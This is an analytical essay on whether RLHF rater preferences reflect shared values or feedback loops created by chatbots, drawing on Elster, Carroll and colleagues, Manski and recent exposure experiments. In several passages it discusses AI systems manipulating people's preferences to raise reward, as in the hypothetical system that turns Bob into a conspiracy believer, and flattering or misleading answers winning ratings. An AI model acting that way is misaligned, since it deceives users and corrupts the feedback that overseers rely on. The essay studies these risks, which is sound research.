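In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) asked why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants may depend on what people can get. In the fable behind the title, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If all that matters is satisfying wants, nobody harms the fox by keeping the grapes from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them out of reach. Philosophers call a preference like this an adaptive preference.

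According to a preface to a later edition, Elster had two objections to satisfying adaptive preferences. The first is that if people's preferences adapted without limit, anything would satisfy them, so we couldn't use satisfaction to decide what to do. The second is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, even if he is content without them.

The first objection applies to the simple loop in which people's taste fully follows the model. They end up equally satisfied whether the model writes only A or only B, so their satisfaction can't help a developer choose between the two. The second applies to someone who wants an assistant to admit when it is unsure but never finds one that does. She eventually decides that "I'm not sure" is a useless answer, and she votes against the first model that gives it.

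Elster used "adaptive preference" to mean an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach, according to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Many preferences formed by a loop probably arise differently. Most people who get used to bullet points never longed for paragraphs, so familiarity explains their preference better. Elster's argument is therefore strongest for things that people once asked for and no model offered.

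### Which preferences should count

If a model changes what someone wants, a developer has to decide whether to serve the old preferences, the new ones or some combination. Carroll and colleagues represent this choice mathematically. An AI system takes an action $a_t$ in a situation $s_t$, and the person's reward for it is $R_\theta(s_t, a_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the person's state of mind. The system's actions can change $\theta$, so the same action in the same situation can later have a different reward.

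In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, which would turn him into a believer. At first, Bob's reward is −100 for seeing a conspiracy theory and 10 for being left alone. Once he believes, his reward for seeing one is 100. Suppose the system maximises

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t)$$

which adds up his rewards according to what he wants at each moment. Over two rounds, converting Bob earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three rounds, converting him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30, so a system that plans three rounds ahead will convert him.

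Carroll and colleagues compare eight proposals for which preferences a system should serve.

| Proposal | Preferences that count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | What the person wants at each moment | Encourages the system to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final | What the person wants at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so almost any influence can pay off |
| Initial | What the person wanted at the start | Can lock people into old preferences, and may still change them as a side effect |
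| Natural shifts | What the person would have wanted at each moment without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve their preferences, and doesn't rule out all unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | What the person wants at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how those wants develop | Often leaves the system with almost nothing it may do |
| Myopic | What the person wants now, ignoring later effects | Some influence pays off at once, as with clickbait, and the system becomes less capable |
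| Privileged | One set of preferences that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and serving it can still change the person |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing is acceptable |

Ordinary RLHF may resemble the "final" proposal, because raters judge an answer after reading it. If the answer has flattered or misled them, that will affect their rating. Carroll and colleagues make this comparison under simplifying assumptions, and they note that RLHF also resembles the myopic proposal if one looks at whole replies.

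Sticking to a person's initial preferences can also fail. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition will change his mind and make him miserable. Collecting new ratings may not help someone whose preferences have already changed, because if Bob believes in conspiracy theories when the developer asks again, he will ask for more of them.

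The last proposal requires

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

where $\pi$ is the system's way of behaving, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is doing nothing, and $EU_\theta$ is the total reward that a person in state $\theta$ would expect. Converting Bob fails this test, because his original self objects. Both towns' assistants would pass if even people who preferred the other style would rather have this assistant than none. The test can therefore exclude a harmful assistant without settling which of two acceptable ones is better.

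The definition of a population value is closest to the "natural shifts" proposal, since it depends on what people would want if earlier models had been different. It has a similar weakness, in that it can exclude good preferences. If a chatbot taught people to check sources and they came to prefer answers that cite sources, the definition would exclude that preference, even though most people would call the change progress.

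Another example from Carroll and colleagues further weakens the argument from origins. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but is glad of the nudges once she has started. The rewards and the effects of the system's actions are the same as in Bob's case. Yet many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, so a preference can't be illegitimate merely because a system produced it.

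One could reply that the mathematics leaves out the relevant difference, that Bob now holds false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might help, but they doubt that developers could record everything that matters. Checking for false beliefs also wouldn't settle every case, because neither Ashby's taste nor Barton's has to rest on one.

### What developers want from raters

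A developer might not need raters to have independent preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters.

In the first role, extension, raters apply the developer's judgement to cases its staff have no time to consider. The developer can overrule any rating it disagrees with. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category, partly because OpenAI screened raters for agreement with its researchers.

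In the second case, ratings give the developer evidence about something, such as whether a medicine's dose is correct or what a community finds offensive. Raters need relevant knowledge to judge the dose, but to show what a community finds offensive, they usually need to be a representative sample of it.

In the third, authority, raters act as a small legislature, and their decisions give the developer a reason to change the model even if the developer disagrees. A single rater lacks this authority, but Coyne argues that a group can have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to give them this role.

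Coyne doesn't discuss feedback loops, but a loop would affect each role differently. When ratings are used for extension, they only need to generalise to what the developer's staff would say. It does no harm if raters learned their taste from chatbots, as long as the staff share that taste. But the developer can't present the results as what the public wants. Coyne warns that developers who do something similar may appear to pass responsibility to raters while keeping control.

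Ratings count as evidence only if raters' judgements are independent of the model. Suppose each rater correctly identifies the more accurate of two answers 60% of the time. If 101 raters err independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all learned the same misleading cue from the same assistant and always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, no more often than a single rater. High agreement could then be a sign of shared exposure. However, if a developer only wants to know what its current customers like, people who use its chatbot every day are the right people to ask.

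Raters' preferences have authority only if the raters are representative and nobody has manipulated them. Voters get many of their views from campaigns and newspapers, and an election can still be legitimate if there is no fraud or intimidation. Similarly, raters may have authority even if years of chatbot use shaped their taste, but not if the model being evaluated deceived them into approving it. There is no agreed way to tell where ordinary influence ends and manipulation begins. A fair vote in Ashby also wouldn't give its residents authority over Barton's assistant.

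Coyne recommends choosing the role separately for each quality of a model. He would leave tone mainly to the developer, treat factual accuracy as a matter of evidence, and give representative raters authority over political controversies. Under this division, a loop that affects only bullet points does little damage, because developers don't need the public's permission to use them. But the public may have a legitimate interest in some aspects of tone, such as warmth, which affected how much people wanted AI companionship in the month-long trial.

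### Standards other than preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't treat preferences as the target, because people construct preferences from their values and reasons. A preference is therefore evidence of what matters to someone, but it may be misleading. The researchers also point out that raters usually judge answers against criteria rather than report what they would enjoy. OpenAI asked its contractors whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, much as a driving examiner reports whether a learner drove safely rather than whether the ride was enjoyable.

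Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging a general-purpose assistant against the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It allows people's values to change but doesn't manipulate them, and it considers other people's interests.

By this standard, a flattering model can be bad even if 90% of its users love it. The standard may also give a reason to choose between the two towns' assistants. Barton's seems closer to the ideal for hard personal decisions, regardless of what people in Ashby have learned to like, but Ashby's may be better for a tax form with one correct answer.

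But raters still have to decide whether an answer meets the standard. If everyone learns what "helpful" means from the same few chatbots, the feedback loop can still influence ratings by changing how raters understand the word. Raters might sincerely report that a bulleted answer is more helpful because they have learned that helpful answers have bullets.

Someone must also choose the standard. If developers chose it, their preferences would replace the public's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by an AI system to negotiate its standards, with different standards for different systems. They argue that people with different values can more easily agree on a few rules than on a complete ranking of outcomes. If people can't agree, each group could use its own system where this does little harm to others, as Ashby and Barton already do.

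Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when one group's system harms others, developers could follow rules that people would hypothetically agree to. In practice, the developer would often have to work out what those rules are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that fair agreement needs political institutions as well as technical methods.

The negotiators would presumably use chatbots too, so models could influence the standards as well as the ratings. Negotiation still has one advantage over voting on pairs of answers, because negotiators have to give reasons that others can challenge. Someone from Barton could ask whether recommendations reduce mistakes on tax forms, and the two towns could compare their error rates.

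## Tests that could tell a shared value from a loop

Ashby and Barton are easy to compare because their residents are alike and only their assistants differ. Most real raters are more like residents of a single town. They read answers from the same few chatbots, and nobody can check what they would have liked if they had read different ones. Finding more raters who agree doesn't solve this problem.

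### Why agreement can't settle the question

In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), the economist Charles Manski asked what researchers can learn when people in the same group tend to behave alike. The members may influence each other, or they may have similar backgrounds. Manski, whose analysis appeared in a journal in 1993, called the difficulty of telling these explanations apart the reflection problem. In a 2006 lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, he compared it to watching a person and their image in a mirror. Someone who knew nothing about mirrors could watch the two move together for years without working out which one made the other move.

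A simplified version of his equation is

$$y_i = \beta m + \gamma z_i + u_i$$

Here $y_i$ could be how strongly person $i$ leans towards bullet points, and $m$ the average lean in the person's group. Something in the person's background, such as years of office work, is $z_i$, and $\gamma$ is its effect. Everything else goes into $u_i$, which averages zero. The number $\beta$ is the share of the group's lean that each person takes on. Averaging over the group and solving for $m$ gives

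$$m = \frac{\gamma \bar z}{1-\beta}$$

If background alone would produce a lean of 5 percentage points and $\beta$ is 0.5, the lean grows to 10 points, because people take on half of the 5 points, then half of the extra 2.5, and so on. But a survey that finds a 10-point lean fits other histories just as well.

| History | Lean from background alone | $\beta$ | Lean in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
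| No influence | 10 points | 0 | 10 points |
| Moderate influence | 5 points | 0.5 | 10 points |
| Strong influence | 2 points | 0.8 | 10 points |
| People tire of what is common | 15 points | −0.5 | 10 points |

Chatbot raters seldom meet, so most of their influence on each other would pass through models trained on earlier raters' choices. The arithmetic is the same as for direct influence if a model reproduces the raters' average lean, and the effect is larger if training exaggerates that lean.

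Comparing groups sometimes helps. Suppose that within any one country, each extra year of office work adds 1 point to a person's lean. If people in one country average a year more than people in another, their average lean should be 1 point higher. If it is 2 points higher, influence within countries could explain the extra point, and $\beta$ would be 0.5. This works only if office experience varies both within and between countries and nothing else about the countries affects the lean. A country with many office workers may also have schools that teach everyone to write in lists. Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, explains that in a linear model like this one, data on behaviour can't separate an effect like that of the schools from influence between people.

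The method fails completely if everyone belongs to a single group, and users of the same few chatbots are nearly a single group. Cohen-Cole (2004) argued that researchers can solve this problem when people respond to several groups at once. People who use different mixtures of assistants might be such a case, as long as they didn't choose their mixture to suit their existing tastes.

### What a thousand similar raters are worth

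Shared exposure also makes a large survey less informative than it looks. Averaging $n$ independent judgements divides their variance by $n$. If every two judgements have a correlation of $r$, the average is less precise, and the $n$ raters carry only as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With $r$ at 0.05, 1,000 raters count as about 20, and a million raters would also count as about 20.

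Even a correlation of 0.05 allows people's answers to shift together a lot. Suppose developers built different early chatbots in many alternative histories, and people split evenly between answers A and B on average across those histories. With a correlation of 0.05, the share who choose A would typically vary by about 11 percentage points across histories.

A survey of 1,000 people in one of these histories has a margin of error of about 3 points for what people choose now, but about 22 points for what they would choose across all the histories. The second margin is larger because sharing a history makes people's choices correlated. Nobody can calculate this correlation from the survey itself, because everyone in it has lived through the same history and any shift they share looks like ordinary agreement.

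Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, study a related problem in models that influence their own future training data. A chance error in one round carries over by changing the data collected in the next. In their tests, ordinary confidence regions were about right for the best model on the current data, but often missed the stable model, which retraining would leave unchanged. The tests used simulations and a system for routing questions between language models, so they don't show how large the problem is with human raters.

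### Differences between age groups

HUMAINE's age groups ranked models differently, which could mean that younger and older people have different values or that they have used chatbots to different degrees.

Suppose 70% of younger people and 50% of older people choose bullet points, and 80% of younger people and 20% of older people use a chatbot every day. Either age or chatbot use could explain the whole difference in preference.

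| Share who choose bullet points | Younger, daily users | Younger, others | Older, daily users | Older, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If only age matters | 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| If only exposure matters | 77% | 43% | 77% | 43% |

Both rows produce the same totals for each age group, so researchers have to compare heavy and light users of the same age. They couldn't do this if all younger people used chatbots daily and no older people did.

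Exposure is also hard to measure. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a study of how people judge messages that might be AI-written, found that younger, more educated and better-paid people were especially likely to write messages with chatbots. Participants from households with incomes over $100,000 did so 48.5% more often than those from households below $50,000, although their overall use of chatbots was only 7.8% higher. A survey of only how often people use chatbots would therefore show these groups as nearly equal, and it would miss the chatbot-written messages that people receive.

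### Asking people with different histories

The simplest check is to test a model on held-out raters, keeping the answers and instructions the same and changing only the people. For InstructGPT, the new raters agreed with the old ones. Such agreement would be expected if the two groups shared values, but also if both had learned their taste from the same chatbots. Disagreement would be more informative, since it would show that the original ratings don't generalise even to similar people.

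The test is more useful when the new raters have had little exposure to models. If heavy and light users of the same age and education make similar choices, exposure probably hasn't changed their preferences much. If heavy users favor typical chatbot style more than light users do, a loop is more plausible.

*Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), a study of how the presentation of generated text affects readers, found that people who used AI writing tools every day were more comfortable reading such text than less frequent users. Daily and weekly users also trusted it more than people who had never used the tools, but experience explained less than 1% of the variation in trust. People who like AI-written text are also more likely to use it, so the study can't show that use came first. In PRISM, familiarity with language models made no significant difference to the tone people preferred.

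Researchers could reduce the effect of general enthusiasm for AI by comparing two groups who use different assistants equally often. Enthusiasm should be similar in both groups, and it wouldn't explain why each group preferred its own assistant's style. But people may have chosen their assistant because they already liked its style, and only random assignment can rule that out.

### Assigning the exposure at random

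In a good experiment, researchers would randomly assign people to assistants that differ in one feature, such as how often they use lists. After a few months, everyone would choose between the same unlabelled answers. If exposure affects preferences, each group should lean towards the style it has been reading, or away from it if people get tired of it. Otherwise, the groups should make similar choices.

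Everyone would then stop using the assistants for a few weeks and choose again. A preference that disappears during the break may reflect only short-lived familiarity. That preference could still sustain a feedback loop, because most users never take such a break, but it would be easy to reverse.

Several experiments have parts of this design. The month-long trial of warm and cold models varied one feature and found an effect on people's interest in AI companionship. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a model about relationships every day for five days. Versions of the model differed in how much information they had about the user. How close participants felt to the model and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on the version. This looks like an effect of exposure, but every group talked to an AI, so there was no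 unexposed group for comparison. Participants may also have changed their ratings because they were answering the same questions for the fifth time.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, then randomly assigned them a partner for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. They conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again.

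But most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to another person and found it better than they had expected. In the group that talked to an AI, the share who wanted one rose by only about two points, from 67.7%. In the group that talked to a person, the share who wanted an AI fell from 62.2% to 45.5%. They also rated human partners as much less judgemental after the conversation than before it. The wording of the two questions differed slightly, so the changes are approximate. A third group that talked to nobody would have made the result much clearer.

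The same paper reports a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice.

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI for personal issues, at the start | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

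Using ChatGPT every day apparently wasn't enough to change this preference, because it hardly changed among people who discussed non-personal topics. But randomly assigned groups of this size should seldom start as far apart as 31.6% and 20.2%. The analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who disliked discussing personal matters with an AI may have been more likely to drop out of the group assigned to do so. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, which probably removes some, but perhaps not all, of this bias.

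Exposure can also change what people believe rather than what they like. Manski distinguishes imitating others because you want to be like them from imitating them because you think they know something. Participants in Shi and colleagues' study rated an AI as considerably more supportive after talking to it than they had expected, so they may have learned something about AI without acquiring a new taste. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), a small study of people writing advertisements, those who had used a Spanish-language model first relied less on an English one later, perhaps because the Spanish model had disappointed them.

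For formatting, researchers could separate these explanations by showing people the same text with and without bullet points and telling them the content is identical. Anyone who chose bullet points because they expected a better answer would no longer have that reason to choose them.

### Running the loop more than once

The most direct test of path dependence would be to run several loops in parallel. Researchers would start with different models, give each its own randomly chosen group of people, and retrain each model on its group's choices. The prompts and outside training data would have to be the same in every loop. If people share settled preferences, the models should become more alike. If the loops create preferences, the models should stay different, and each group should become more satisfied with its own model.

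After several rounds, each group should also judge the other groups' models. Suppose 65% of the people who have used model A prefer it to model B, and 55% of those who have used model B also prefer A. This would suggest that people lean towards A, and that using a model adds about 5 points to its support. If each group judged just its own model, researchers would see only that both groups were fairly happy.

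Wei and colleagues have run such loops with simulated users, and the music market experiments divided real people among eight separate worlds. Running separate loops with real people would be expensive, because participants would need to avoid other chatbots while researchers repeatedly retrained the models. Even if the loops converged, that wouldn't prove that people share values, because enough common training data can make loops converge whatever people want.

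The number of loops matters more than the number of raters in each. Manski notes that research on social influence should treat the interacting group as the unit of study. With two loops of 10,000 raters each, researchers could measure both groups' tastes precisely but would have only two examples of how a loop can end.

### Changing the answers or the ranking

Researchers can show raters writing in styles that current models don't produce. Human writing from before 2022 works because its authors couldn't have picked up their style from ChatGPT. If people have tastes that current models don't satisfy, raters should prefer some of these older styles to model outputs. If exposure to chatbots has changed people's tastes, heavy chatbot users should reject unfamiliar styles more often than light users do.

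In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had rewritten. They tended to prefer the rewritten versions, especially for clarity and excitement, although there was no clear preference for many texts. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) also found that more readers preferred the model-written articles, while about 30% preferred the human-written ones.

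These results are compatible with either view. Models may write more clearly by a standard that readers have always had, and in the study of scientific texts, the prompts often asked for clarity. Readers may also have got used to how models write. To separate these explanations, a study would need to compare how heavy and light users of language models rate the same texts.

Old human writing also differs from model output in quality, effort and purpose. Raters might prefer a good magazine column from 2015 because a professional spent a week on it. A better test would have skilled editors rewrite model answers in older styles without changing the facts. Zhang and colleagues did something similar for values by offering people traditional answers that models seldom write.

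Researchers could test another route for a feedback loop by giving users false rankings. They could tell some users that a middling model is the best available and others that it is one of the worst, then let them choose which models to use. A few months later, all the users would compare unlabelled answers. If the ranking affected only which models they tried, it should make no difference to these blind choices. If there is a loop, users should prefer answers from whichever model the ranking led them to use.

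Salganik and Watts showed people an inverted popularity ranking of songs, but it is unclear whether anyone has done the same with chatbots and then tested people's preferences blind. Researchers would have to deceive participants about products they might rely on, so they would need to limit the test to harmless tasks and explain the deception afterwards.

### What happens afterwards

Another test is whether the answers people choose turn out well for them. Popular answers should usually lead to good results and little regret if ratings reflect what people value. But if models have learned to win approval in other ways, approval and later results should diverge over successive rounds of training.

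*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tested for later harm over three weeks and 12 sessions, and the main finding is in its title. In a separate study, the researchers had people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model without knowing which was which, then pick a favourite. Running both studies on the same people would show whether those who choose the flattering model are the ones who later find interacting with other people more effortful.

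Akbulut and colleagues asked their participants whether they regretted what they had told the AI. Regret is useful when people can see what went wrong, as when a confident answer leads to a bad purchase, but less useful if the loop has also changed their standards. Neither Ashby's residents, whose assistant makes recommendations, nor Barton's would regret having the assistant they have. Researchers therefore also need results that don't depend on taste, such as the number of mistakes on a tax form.

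Behaviour isn't a simple substitute for ratings. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues recorded which model each participant talked to first and which one they sent the most text. These measures matched the participant's stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. People may spend longer with a model because they like it or because they have to keep clarifying what they mean.

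| Test | What stays the same | If values are shared | If there is a loop | Tried on language models? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out raters | Answers and instructions | New raters agree | New raters with similar exposure also agree | Yes | Misses shared exposure |
| Raters with little exposure | Answers, age and education | Heavy and light users choose alike | Heavy users lean towards chatbot style | Partly, without random assignment | Light users are unusual in other ways |
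| Random exposure and a retest | Average tastes at the start | Groups still choose alike | Groups' tastes move apart, perhaps lastingly | Partly, with other outcomes | Trials are short |
| Parallel loops | Prompts, outside data and type of rater | Models become more alike | Models stay apart, each with satisfied users | With simulated users | Needs many separate loops |
| Unfamiliar or older writing | Questions and raters | Styles that suit existing tastes win | Heavy users reject unfamiliar styles more | Yes, but mostly without comparing exposure | Quality also differs |
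| False rankings | The models themselves | Blind choices don't change | People prefer the model they were led to use | Unclear; tried with songs | Requires deception |
| Later outcomes | The answers people chose | Popular answers also work well | Approval and results drift apart | Partly | Standards for regret can change too |

### How many people a test needs

Suppose researchers give one group an assistant that often uses bullet points and another group one that never does. They expect 55% of the first group and 50% of the second to choose bullet points afterwards. The number of independent judgements each group needs is about

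$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With $p_1$ at 0.55 and $p_2$ at 0.50, $n$ comes to about 1,560 per group.

Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion to the number of questions. A person who likes bullet points will tend to choose them repeatedly, so the earlier formula for correlated judgements applies. If two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the numbers are roughly as follows.

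| Judgements per person | Judgements needed per group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 10 | 2,970 | 297 |
| 20 | 4,530 | 227 |
| 50 | 9,220 | 185 |

With this correlation, researchers would need at least about 156 people per group, however many questions they asked. They would also have to enrol more people to allow for dropouts. If they kept the same share of participants as Shi and colleagues did in their 28-day trial, they would have to enrol about 770 people per group to finish with 297.

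These tests would also need enough different questions, because a result from five pairs of answers may depend on those five pairs. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations of how to divide a fixed number of ratings. Using many examples with a few raters each worked best for finding the majority's choice. Measuring how widely opinions varied required fewer examples and generally more than ten raters for each. A comparison between exposed and unexposed groups needs good estimates of how opinions divide within each group, so it should have many raters per question.

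A study of this size couldn't prove that exposure has no effect. If exactly half of each group chose bullet points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3.5 to +3.5 percentage points. Researchers who want to support the shared-values view should decide beforehand on the largest effect they would consider unimportant, and recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.

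### Why these tests are getting harder

People who have never used a language model are becoming hard to find. Of the 530 returning PRISM participants, 76% increased their use of language models between 2023 and 2025, and 4% reduced it. By 2025, only about 11 had never used one. People who still avoid chatbots may distrust technology or have little need for written advice, so their tastes may differ from those of users for reasons other than exposure.

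Manski recommends asking what data show before adding any assumptions, and here they show almost nothing. Suppose 2% of a population have never used a chatbot and 60% of them prefer plain paragraphs. Nobody can observe what the other 98% would have preferred without chatbots, so the share of the whole population who would have preferred plain paragraphs could be anywhere from 1.2% to 99.2%. Researchers can narrow this range by assuming that non-users resemble everyone else, but the narrower range would depend almost entirely on that assumption.

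Language models can't easily stand in for the missing people. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each PRISM-X participant, using the person's profile. It picked the person's favourite of four models 40.1% of the time when it read their actual conversations, and 32.3% of the time when it held its own. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed far more often, in 68.8% of cases. GPT-4o recovered the overall order of the models fairly well, but it has itself learned from human ratings, which makes it a doubtful source of opinions untouched by chatbots.

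Random assignment doesn't fully solve the problem, because people in the comparison group may use chatbots anyway. If a quarter of them had as much exposure as the other group, a true difference of 5 points would appear as 3.75. The study would then need about 2,780 independent judgements per group instead of 1,560.

Short trials can also miss slow changes. If exposure shifted people's preferences by 1 percentage point a month, they would shift by 24 points in two years. But a one-month trial would have to detect a single point, which takes about 39,000 independent judgements per group. Longer trials would avoid this, but developers replace their models often, so participants would have to keep using an old version after other people had switched to a newer one.

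Developers are in the best position to run these tests because they know which model each user has had and for how long, while outside researchers mostly rely on what people remember. Shi and colleagues could analyse what people said to ChatGPT because OpenAI gave them access to the conversations. OpenAI also tried its flattering GPT-4o update on some users before releasing it, so developers can already give different versions to different people. They could keep some groups on different versions for a year, ask everyone to judge the same unlabelled answers, and let outside researchers analyse the results.
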